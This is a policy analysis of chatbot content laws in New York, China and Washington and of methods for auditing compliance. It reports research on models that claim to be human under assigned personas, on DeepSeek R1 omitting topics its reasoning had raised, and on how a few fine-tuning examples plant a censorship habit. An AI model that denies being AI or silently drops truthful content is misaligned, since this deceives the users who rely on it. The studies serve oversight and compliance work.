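One view is that an output should not count as a violation when the user deliberately elicited it, because the ban exists to prevent deception and nobody was deceived. Glukhov and colleagues similarly argue that users who must already know a forbidden text to assemble it from permitted pieces learn nothing from the result. Counting deliberately elicited outputs would also let anyone with enough patience manufacture violations. If experts can break every system, a law that punishes each extracted sentence makes even careful operators violators and pushes all operators toward stricter filters.

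The argument for counting these outputs as violations is that a chat log records what users typed, not what they believed. A lonely 14-year-old, whom New York's law is meant to protect, may spend as long coaxing "I love you" out of a companion chatbot as someone trying to break the rule. The law bans personal opinions whether "prompted or unprompted", so the legislature has already rejected the excuse that the user asked, at least for opinions. A general exemption for deliberate attempts would let operators use that excuse for almost any output. A screenshot of the output may also mislead people who don't know how the user obtained it.

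The user's age is a better guide than the amount of effort the user put in. Effort does distinguish a plain question from an attack, and the Munich court held OpenAI responsible for copied lyrics partly because the prompts were simple. But the prankster and the teenager both worked hard, so effort doesn't distinguish between them. For a rule against deception, the first answer seems right for adults who knowingly dictate the sentence, and the second for children.

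An extracted sentence can be evidence of weak safeguards even when it isn't a violation, though how much it proves is open to dispute. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model shortly after its launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since listed which harms the model's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not designed to prevent, and drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. On a scale like that, a sentence that took an expert an evening to extract would rank well below a published method that lets a child get the same sentence in a minute.

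## China's keyword lists and pass marks

China has gone further than the American states in setting numerical requirements for what chatbots write. Under its national standard, at least 90% of a model's answers to a set of test questions must be free of 31 listed risks. The standard also recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords. Whether an answer passes depends on its meaning, although the standard looks like a set of surface-level rules.

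### From broad bans to numbers

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content such as incitement to overturn the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". These are all rules about meaning, and the Measures contain no keyword list or pass mark.

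TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, set the numbers in February 2024. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, sorts unacceptable content into 31 risks: eight about politics and public order, nine about discrimination, five about business misconduct, seven about the rights of other people, and two about wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

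The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It keeps the 31 risks and the main figures but moves most of the figures to an appendix marked "for reference".

| Subject | Figure | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly | Recommended | Reference appendix |
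| Questions that test for the 31 risks | At least 2,000, updated monthly | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| Questions to refuse, and questions to answer | At least 500 of each | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| Acceptable answers | At least 90%, in a sample of at least 1,000 questions | Required | 90% in the main text, sample size in the appendix |
| Refusals of questions to refuse | At least 95%, in a sample of at least 300 | Required | Reference appendix |
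| Refusals of questions to answer | At most 5%, in a sample of at least 300 | Required | Reference appendix |
| Acceptable training data | At least 96% when people check it, 98% when software does | Required | Reference appendix |

Neither document supplies the keywords, so each company compiles its own list. It needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, and the company decides what the other 7,500 keywords cover.

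Keyword lists are tools for finding content that may carry one of the 31 risks, and an answer that contains a keyword doesn't automatically break the rules. Companies use keywords to filter training data, check what users type and help grade test answers. The 2025 standard also requires keyword libraries or similar technology to check answers that a model generates on the user's own device. New York's pronoun clause, by contrast, made the word itself part of the offense.

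The limits on refusals discourage companies from blocking every answer that contains a listed keyword, as ChatGPT did with the name "David Mayer". The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A model that blocked every answer containing a sensitive name would probably refuse more than 5% of the questions it should answer, and so fail. New York's law and California's AB 489 set no limit on blocking harmless answers.

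The 2024 document also required companies to take measures such as suspending the service if a user entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23% for five attempts and 64% for twenty, so a daily cap helps. However, the cap counts only the attempts that the company detects, and the 2025 standard lets each company choose its own number.

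### How filing gives the numbers force

The catalog entry *GB/T 45654-2025* classes the 2025 standard as a recommended national standard, so it is not compulsory by itself, and "shall" in its text describes what a company must do to conform. The Interim Measures, which are binding, require any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities.

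The numbers matter when a company files. TC260 told companies to assess themselves, or hire someone to do it, and to submit the report with their filing. For an in-house assessment, the legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality had to sign. A company that missed a requirement could explain why, or show that another measure worked as well. Missing a recommended figure, such as the 10,000 keywords, did not affect the overall result. The stated purpose of the 2025 standard is to support filing, registration and testing.

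By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed this process, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). The total had reached 1,245 by October 31, 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that run on an already filed model had completed a simpler local registration. Each application must display the name and filing number of its model.

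Operators have limited control over a rented model. The 2024 document partly made up for this by requiring them to use a model that its developer had already filed, so someone with access to the weights has had to test it.

Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the regulator may take down public services that skip the filing, and that app stores must verify compliance before listing certain services. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed more than six million items of illegal information. These totals don't show how often companies were punished for scoring below 90%. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in an introduction to its English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, doubts that the stricter measures can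 be enforced, because competition is fierce and companies release new models quickly.

### What a 90% pass mark allows

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 test questions and still pass. The questions target the 31 risks, and ordinary users mostly ask about other things, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use. The standard applies the pass mark to the model's raw output, so an output filter can't raise the score and a company has to train the model until it passes. A filter can still keep most of the remaining failures from reaching users.

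Passing the test doesn't make the remaining failures lawful. Article 4 of the Interim Measures sets no acceptable failure rate, and a provider that discovers illegal content must stop or remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The pass mark determines whether the service is good enough to file, but the provider must still correct each failure it finds afterwards. This combination suits a language model better than the early Washington bill's requirement to "prevent" an output.

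A model can have a high average score even if it fails every question on one subject. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain only 50 on a given political risk, or 2.5% of the total. A model could fail every question on three such risks, answer everything else acceptably and still expect to score 92.5%. The documents set no separate pass mark for each risk.

Chance also affects the result. Suppose a company draws 1,000 questions at random from a very large bank, and people grade the answers without mistakes. The model passes if it fails 100 or fewer.

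| True failure rate on the bank | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
| 9% | 88% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

A sample of 1,000 therefore distinguishes an 8% failure rate from a 12% rate very well, but a model right at the limit has about an even chance of passing. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, the sample covers half of it and chance matters less. Neither document specifies how often a company may retry with a new sample. A model with a true failure rate of 11% would have about a 50% chance of passing at least once in four independent attempts.

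The refusal tests are less precise because they may use as few as 300 questions. With 300 questions, a model that wrongly refuses 7% of harmless questions would still meet the 5% limit about one time in ten.

A sample of 1,000 answers is too small to support a much stricter rule. Even if all of them were acceptable, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million answers.

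The sample also can't show how the model behaves on questions outside the company-written bank. The 2025 standard suggests training the model on a bank of risky questions and then retesting it, but it doesn't require the official test to use different questions. If a company uses the same questions for both, the score may mostly show that the model has learned those questions.

### Filters around the model and habits inside it

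Text that vanishes from the screen is a sign of a filter outside the model. In November 2026, AIthropology Lab asked nine models about feminism in China, in Spanish and Chinese, and saw text vanish twice (*The answers that disappear*, 2026). In one test, DeepSeek's app had searched the web for whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts, opened five pages and started to summarize them before the text vanished.

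Error messages are another sign. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and sent them in Chinese to DeepSeek's R1 model through the company's API. Four requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned nothing, together 1.9% of the requests.

More often, R1's final answer avoided the subject. For 72 topics (11%), its written reasoning mentioned the topic, but the answer contained none of the topic's key words. Neither problem occurred with 20 uncontroversial topics. Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answers with R1's. Words such as "objective" and "transparency" were often missing from R1's answers, though the two models may also differ in style.

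Behavior that remains in downloaded weights must come from training. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 did not answer properly, leaving out any that three American models flagged as unsafe. In 97.3% of cases, R1 gave a stock statement favorable to China instead of refusing, without writing out any reasoning first. Since the researchers had kept only questions that triggered this behavior in English, they then tried the same questions in other languages and on other DeepSeek models.

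| Model and language | Refusals and stock answers |
|---|---|
| R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| V3, English | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models trained on R1's output, English | 0.15–0.30% |

These rates are far higher than those Qiu and colleagues found, partly because Naseh and colleagues had selected questions that R1 avoided, and partly because the studies define censorship differently. Only one of them counts a patriotic stock answer that repeats the topic's key words as censored. When Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive subjects, without selecting for ones R1 avoided, R1 still avoided more than 90% of the questions on each of 86 subjects.

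They also showed how little training it takes to create such a habit. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and uncensored answers to the other nine. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, but the habit spread to other sensitive subjects, much as the goblin habit in OpenAI's models had spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

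China's limit on refusals may encourage stock answers. A model that recites an official position has not refused, so it can stay under the 5% limit without answering the user's question. No study has shown that this is why DeepSeek trained R1 as it did.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked models about political figures and found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Some of the answers counted as refusals only said that the model did not know the person.

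Newer Chinese models also differ from one another. In a September 2026 test by the German company Aleph Alpha covering 967 sensitive topics, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). But when Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and cited extensive documentation.

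These studies all used different questions, so subtracting one rate from another doesn't show how much the filters add to the effect of training. In practice, someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it abroad gets the trained behavior without the hosted app's filter, and nobody has to file that private copy.

The censorship habits can also be removed. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that the company Interpretic AI measured censorship in Qwen3.8-27B and released a version without it on October 31. The company has an interest in showing that its version is needed, and nobody had independently repeated its measurements by November 1.

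### How word lists age

Chinese internet users have long replaced filtered words with others that sound alike. The official slogan of a "harmonious society" made "harmony" (héxié) slang for censorship, and users then wrote "river crab" (héxiè) instead. Some also write "May 35th" to refer to the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests on June 4, 1989, because June 4 is the 35th day counting from May 1.

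A filter that lists "June 4" misses the substitute "May 35th" until someone adds it. Adding it blocks little legitimate text because the date doesn't exist. Adding "river crab" does more harm because it also blocks recipes and restaurant menus. As users switch to more ordinary words, a company that adds those words to its list will block more legitimate text, which brings it closer to the 5% limit on refusals.

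Such a filter can also block children's characters. Critics of Chinese leader Xi Jinping compare him to Winnie the Pooh, and CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Qwen has "no tolerance" for the character. If a model avoids the name altogether, it also refuses a parent who asks for a bedtime story about Pooh.

The recommended weekly update deals with new words fairly quickly. If a company updates its list only once a week, a substitute word that appears just after one update can go unblocked for almost a week. An on-device filter takes longer because it gets a new list only when the device is online.

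Training takes longer to update than a keyword list but covers more wordings. A model that has learned what "May 35th" refers to may treat it like "June 4" without a separate entry. But it can't recognize a code that users invented after its training unless the conversation explains it. A downloaded copy also stays the same until someone retrains or replaces it, so it may keep avoiding subjects that are no longer sensitive and freely discuss ones that have become so.

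### The purpose and the objections

The stated purpose of the Interim Measures is to promote the healthy development of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organizations. Zou and Zhang, who study law and journalism, describe them as an attempt to reduce the risks of public AI services, particularly risks concerning information content. American and European laws also deal with many of the 31 risks, including defamation, discrimination, and violations of privacy and copyright.

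Most criticism concerns the political categories. A ban on harming the nation's image can cover an accurate report of a government failure, and companies applying the ban have good reason to be cautious. Qiu and colleagues object especially to silent omissions, because users may believe they have received a complete answer, whereas after a refusal they would know to look elsewhere.

Critics disagree more about the commercial cost of the controls. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026) summarizes an East Asia Forum article that calls them a "stability tax" on China's AI ambitions. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have built models that compete worldwide despite the controls.

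Better enforcement would not answer the political objection, because a model can pass the test by leaving out true statements about June 4, 1989. Omitting them more consistently raises its score and leaves its users less informed.

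## Washington's required notice and its ban on claiming to be human

From January 1, 2027, Washington's chatbot law requires operators to tell users that a companion chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" and to take reasonable measures to keep it from claiming to be human. The second duty is much harder to meet, because in tests, models with a human persona often didn't disclose that they were AI.

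### From "prevent" to "reasonable measures"

Governor Bob Ferguson requested HB 2225 and signed it on March 24, 2026, according to the law firm Hunton. The Washington State Legislature's first version, *House Bill 2225* (2026), did not ban claims to be human. *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) added the ban, and *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) is the final text.

| Subject | Original bill | Substitute | Final law |
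|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to adults | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Always | Always |
| Timing for adults | At the start, every three hours and at each new session | Same | At the start and every three hours |
| Interval for minors | Three hours | One hour | One hour |
| Claims to be human | No clause | The operator "must prohibit and prevent" them | The operator must "implement reasonable measures to prohibit and prevent" them |
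| Users seeking medical advice | No clause | A notice that the chatbot is not a health care professional | No clause |
| Who is an operator | Whoever makes the chatbot available, develops it or controls access to it | Same, except in education | Whoever makes it available or controls access to it |

Under the substitute bill, a single false claim to be human would have broken the law, however hard the operator had tried to prevent it. A court applying the final text has to decide whether the operator took reasonable steps to prevent such claims. The notice requirement has no such qualification, but it hardly needs one, because an operator can guarantee that the notice appears.

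The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) told legislators in February that the bill was too vague and asked for "testable, and objective requirements". The rule on when the notice must appear comes close to meeting that standard, but the requirement to take "reasonable measures" does not.

A breach of either duty counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, explains that users can recover their actual damages, which may be tripled, but no fixed sum per violation. Someone who lost nothing from one false answer might therefore recover very little. Oregon's companion law, which takes effect on the same day, allows at least $1,000 per violation but doesn't define "violation".

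Oregon also divides the notice and the ban differently from Washington. According to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), adults in Oregon get a notice only if a reasonable person would believe they were talking to a human. For minors, the chatbot must not generate statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they were talking to a human. In Mayer Brown's summary, that ban has no "reasonable measures" qualification, so it resembles the wording that Washington dropped.

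### A notice that doesn't depend on the model

A short program can handle the notice. The app displays a fixed sentence when a user opens the chatbot and again every three hours, or every hour for a minor. No prompt or jailbreak can affect this, because the model plays no part in it. The operator can test the program before release and keep a log as proof of when each notice appeared.

The operator still has to decide what "continued interaction" means, since the law doesn't define it. Suppose a woman chats from 7:00 to 7:20 p.m. and comes back at 9:50. If this is all one interaction, her second notice is due by 10:00. If her return starts a new one, it is due at 9:50. The earlier versions of the bill required a notice at each new session, but the final law omits that requirement. It does define a companion chatbot as one that can sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions", which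 suggests that a returning user starts a new interaction.

For minors, the law refers to "continuous" rather than "continued" interaction, and it is unclear whether the legislature intended a different meaning. An operator can avoid the question by showing the notice each time the app is opened and again whenever the interval has passed since the last notice. An operator unsure of its users' ages can also use the one-hour timer for everyone. With this design, a teenager who opens the app 20 times a day for three minutes each time would see 20 notices in an hour of total use.

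Voice conversations need a spoken notice, because the user may not be looking at a screen to see a banner. The law exempts stand-alone smart speakers only if they neither sustain relationships nor tend to provoke emotional responses, so a companion that talks is usually covered. The software can play a recorded sentence at the start and again at the first pause after, say, two hours and fifty minutes. This is as reliable as a banner, whereas a model asked to speak the notice itself might sometimes omit it.

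Some companion chatbots run inside another company's app, such as a messaging service, where the operator can't add a banner. The operator's server can send the notice as a message with fixed wording, but it will soon scroll off the screen. Both companies might be operators, since the term covers anyone who "makes available or controls access to" the chatbot. A developer that only rents out the model is probably not an operator, because the final text no longer includes "develops".

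*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies building on a model can leave such notices out. It argues that the model itself should also say it is AI whenever a user asks directly. This would protect users of an app whose operator ignores the law, but the protection would be only as reliable as training can make the model's answer.

Even if the notice appears exactly on time, the chatbot can contradict it in the next reply. If the user asks "What was that?", the chatbot might answer "Just a legal thing, you know I'm real".

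### What counts as claiming to be human

The answer "Yes, I am" is a false claim if the user asked "Are you human?" but a correct disclosure if the user asked "Are you an AI?" A checker that reads only the output can't distinguish the two cases, just as it couldn't determine whom "I" referred to under New York's pronoun clause. Washington's ban on claiming to be human is therefore also a semantic rule.

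The law also covers more than explicit claims to be human, because the operator must take reasonable measures against "any output that refutes or conflicts with" the notice. The verdicts in the table are interpretations, since the law is not yet in force and no court has applied it.

| Output | Situation | Does it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, I'm a real person. | The user sincerely asks | Yes, the law expressly covers answers to this question |
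| As a mother of two, I know how hard bedtime is. | The user wants parenting advice | Yes, because it conflicts with the notice |
| As a mother of two, I know how hard bedtime is. | A mother wants help with a letter to a school | No, "I" is the user |
| "I'm as human as you are," said the stranger. | The user wants a ghost story | No, a character is speaking |
| Human, and proud of it! | The chatbot is playing a ship's captain, and the user asks, "Are you human, Captain?" | Disputable |
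| Only until my first coffee. | The user jokingly asks, "Are you a robot?" | Probably not, if the joke is obvious |
| Does it matter? I'm here for you. | The user sincerely asks | Probably not, because it claims nothing |

A search for the word "human" would flag the ghost story, the captain and even "I'm not human", but it would miss "a real person" and both mothers.

In role-play, Gausen and colleagues treat "Are you a human?" as a question about identity, which the chatbot should always answer truthfully, and "Are you my girlfriend?" as a question about a role, to which it may answer yes. By that standard, the chatbot playing the captain should step out of character. The user may only have been addressing the character, but a brief interruption does much less harm than misleading someone who really wanted to know.

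This distinction helps less with unprompted statements. A companion chatbot playing a girlfriend might write "I just got back from the gym", which literally conflicts with the notice. The law has no exception for role-play, so a strict reading would forbid much of what companion apps offer adults. The legislature probably didn't intend that, since it wrote a separate list of restrictions for minors that includes "mimicking romantic partnership". A court could rely on the phrase "reasonable measures" to distinguish a game that both sides understand from a deception.

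### What models answer when people ask

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested how often models admit to being AI. For *RealityTest* (2026), 784 people from 49 countries read descriptions of conversations and wrote or recorded what they would say to find out whether they were dealing with a human. The researchers then gave 17 text models and six speech models roles such as customer service agent or AI companion, and asked them the participants' direct questions. The role instructions didn't mention disclosure.

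The text models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of their answers, depending on the model, and the speech models in 10% to 57%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed this in 13% of its answers and the later GPT-5.1 in 86%, so a developer can apparently change this behavior a lot between models.

These figures don't directly measure breaches of Washington's rule, because an answer that failed to disclose could be either a false claim or an evasion like "Does it matter?" But they do set an upper limit: if Haiku disclosed in 92% of its answers, at most 8% can have been plain claims to be human, assuming the model grading the answers made no mistakes.

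The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did (26% against 18% for text). Even Haiku disclosed less than half the time for some wordings. An operator that tests its chatbot only with "Are you an AI?" may therefore see a much higher disclosure rate than its users do.

Only 31% of the participants' messages asked directly whether the chatbot was human, while 18% asked something personal, such as "Are you married?", and 11% asked for proof, such as a video call. A chatbot that answers the marriage question with "Yes, twelve years this June" contradicts the notice, even though the user didn't ask whether it was human. The published disclosure rates cover only the direct questions, so they miss this kind of breach.

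The system prompt strongly affected how often models disclosed that they were AI. In a follow-up on the best-performing models, disclosure fell from 75–91% with no role to 52–78% with one. Adding "Always stay in character" lowered it further, and "Never say you are AI" reduced it to 3–27%. An operator that used the last instruction could hardly argue that it had taken reasonable measures. An operator that tells a companion to stay in character should test how this affects its answers, even though the instruction looks more innocent. Adding 20 earlier turns of conversation had no consistent effect, raising disclosure in some scenarios and lowering it in others.

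An audit of professional personas supports the same conclusion. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models under the same six system prompts and asked them four questions about their expertise, such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" A judge model checked 19,200 answers for any acknowledgment of being AI.

| System prompt | Answers acknowledging AI |
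|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Diep's questions didn't ask whether the model was an AI, so an answer that didn't mention being an AI isn't necessarily a claim to be human. But some models described going through medical school and a residency and performing thousands of operations. These answers would conflict with Washington's notice and might also break California's ban on implying a medical license. The prompts encouraged such answers by assigning the models human careers, such as that of a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience.

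Larger models did not consistently disclose more often, so an operator can't rely on a larger model to solve the problem. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the prompt helped much more, raising the neurosurgeon persona's disclosure rate from 22.7% to 66.6%. "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2%, perhaps because it doesn't explain how honesty applies to a role. Replacing "You are" with "You are roleplaying as" lowered it to 12.4%. The effect of the first instruction ranged from a drop of 8 percentage points in one model to a rise of almost 90 in another, so an operator has to test it on the model it uses.

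An operator could also use a classifier to detect questions about identity and have the app, rather than the model, reply with a fixed sentence such as "I'm an AI, not a person." Questions like "Are you married?" would still reach the model, and an output filter would have to catch any false answer.

In both studies, researchers wrote the models' personas. A commercial companion app adds its own training, prompts and filters, which could make disclosure more or less common. Newer models may also disclose more reliably. Even so, an operator takes an obvious risk if it gives a model a human biography and assumes the model will still say it is an AI.

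### Whether the notice helps

According to the law's findings, companion chatbots "may blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction, potentially leading to emotional dependency". Reminders may do little to prevent this, since telling people that they were talking to an AI changed almost nothing in two recent experiments.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a constant banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human", which is nearly Washington's wording. They showed no detectable difference from people who saw no banner in how much they trusted the chatbot, how sure they were of being in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

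A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. It slightly reduced their trust but did not reliably change their view of the conflict or their willingness to make up. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that developers need to improve the chatbot's behavior. Washington's law addresses some of this behavior for minors by requiring reasonable measures against "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment" and against making a child feel guilty for leaving.

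*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a persuasion experiment in which 1,500 British adults rated their support for a policy on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for it.

| What participants saw | Average shift toward the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

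Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, so few had overlooked it. A more likely explanation is that the label gave them no new information, because at least 98% of every group, including the group without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. Disclosing what the chatbot was trying to do gave people new information and halved its influence. By analogy, a notice that a companion app earns money by keeping people talking might have more effect than a notice that the app is software, though neither experiment tested this.

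The notice would matter more to people who are unsure whether they are talking to an AI. In the survey behind *RealityTest*, 62.6% of 503 British participants had at some point wondered whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Of the 356 such experiences collected from the survey and Reddit, 277 concerned customer service and seven concerned AI companions or therapy, partly because many more people use customer service than companions. But Washington's law exempts ordinary customer service bots and requires the notice mainly where users already know they are talking to an AI.

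Both experiments recruited adults for a single short conversation, so they can't show how a notice affects a child or someone who has used an AI companion for months. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people who see the same AI disclaimer repeatedly may stop noticing it. Changing the notice's color or wording from time to time might help, and the law allows this as long as the notice stays clear and conspicuous.

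Jon Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, raised a different objection at a January hearing. He argued in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* that a notice every three hours can't counter a chatbot that constantly refers to itself in the first person. The legislature did not add first-person language to its list of manipulative techniques, so it avoided the problems of New York's pronoun clause. Pincus is probably right that one sentence has little effect against hours of conversation, but the experiments suggest that even a constant banner wouldn't have much more effect.

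Reminders might also harm some users, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarized in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They note that people become attached to companions while knowing that these aren't human. Some confide in a chatbot because it can't judge or tease them, and confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could backfire by strengthening attachment further. An isolated person may also find it painful to read that their only source of support isn't a person. In the most extreme case, they warn, a reminder could encourage thoughts of dying to join the chatbot, a wish that appeared in the last message of a young person who died by suicide.

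They offer this as a risk to investigate, not a measured effect, and accept that reminders may be useful in some settings. The danger probably depends on when the reminder appears, since one shown during a chat about homework is unlikely to hurt anyone. Laestadius wants research into when operators should send reminders and when they should pause them.

Washington's law requires a notice "at least" every three hours, whatever the user is talking about, and has no provision for pausing the timer. But an operator can show the notice early. After two hours, for example, the software could wait for a calm moment, using a classifier to avoid conversations about loneliness or self-harm. If no such moment came, the notice would still appear at the three-hour limit, so a classifier mistake could make it badly timed but couldn't make it late.

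## How an auditor can measure compliance

An auditor can verify a fixed notice like Washington's from the app's code and logs. To check a ban on certain words, the auditor has to test a sample of the model's replies. A few thousand replies can reveal a common breach but can't rule out a rare one. Rules about meaning are even harder to check, because the checker's mistakes can outnumber the real breaches.

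### An audit of one banned phrase

Suppose a law bans companion chatbots from writing "as your doctor", and an auditor wants to know how often one app does it. The auditor starts by defining a breach as a reply that puts those three words in a row on the user's screen, whatever the capitals, bold type or line breaks. This is a surface-level rule, so "as your doctor told you" counts even though it is harmless. A reply that contains the phrase twice is one breach, because the auditor is counting replies. (Under California's AB 489, which makes each use a violation, the auditor would count uses.)

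To measure how often ordinary users see the phrase, the auditor should draw replies at random from real traffic. Test questions can be a poor substitute. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Without further assumptions, an auditor who finds no violations on such prompts cannot put an upper limit on the violation rate in ordinary use. To measure compliance on health questions, or with users who try to get the phrase, the auditor needs a separate sample and rate for each group.

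If the auditor generates new replies, the app should run with its normal settings. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behavior. If a model would write the phrase in 10% of its replies to some question, always taking the most probable token could hide all of those breaches. The auditor should also record the date and the model version, as well as the number of error messages, since an app that returned only errors would never break the rule.

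A short program then searches the replies. Before trusting a result of zero, the auditor can plant the phrase in 50 replies, with varied formatting, and confirm that the program finds them all. Kaur recommends a similar control for the whole procedure, using a model that can produce the forbidden output. Here the auditor could ask the same questions of a model instructed to pose as a doctor. If that model never uses the phrase either, the questions do too little to elicit it, and the result tells the auditor little about the app.

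Suppose the auditor checks n independent replies and finds no breach. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is

p ≈ 3 / n

Drug regulators use the same "rule of three" for side effects that no patient had in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The table applies the rule of three to a service that sends ten million replies a day. The last column gives the chance that the audit finds no violations even though one reply in 10,000 violates the wording limit.

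| Clean replies | Upper bound on the rate | Breaches a day at that rate | Chance of missing a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 | Almost none |

After 3,000 clean replies, the service could still be producing 10,000 breaches a day, or none, because the bound is only an upper limit. If the auditor finds three breaches in 3,000 replies, the best estimate of the breach rate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.02% to 0.29%.

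Kaur argues that small tests are still useful. About 300 replies without a violation can rule out a violation rate of 1%, and a failure as common as the 44% in Rana's hardest questions would show up almost immediately. The auditor just has to report what the sample supports, for example: "None of 3,000 replies drawn at random from July's traffic contained the phrase, so the rate was probably below 0.1%." Companies rarely give this much detail. In nine public safety documents for leading models, Kaur found only one measure of harmful output with exact counts of both failures and trials.

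### Many answers to one question

An auditor with only 100 questions might collect 30 answers to each and report 3,000 tests. These tests aren't independent, because the question strongly affects whether the model breaks the rule. A model might write "as your doctor" in half of its answers to "Pretend you're my GP" and in none of its answers about pasta, so an auditor who asked about pasta 30 times would learn nothing about how the model answers the GP question.

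A standard correction estimates how many independent answers the sample is worth:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one question are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different questions) to 1 (always the same result). In *Who Gets Named* (2026), models answered 120 prompts 20 times each, and ρ was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent answers. With the same ρ, the auditor's 3,000 answers would be equivalent to about 354 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.1% to roughly 0.85%. Collecting more answers to the same questions hardly helps, because each question can give at most as much information as 1/ρ independent answers, or about four.

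When the auditor finds no breaches, every answer has the same result, so the auditor can't estimate ρ, the correlation between answers to the same question. The cautious choice is to assume that ρ is 1 and count only the 100 questions, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the breach rate. Asking 3,000 different questions once each costs about the same and avoids the problem. Several replies from one conversation need the same correction.

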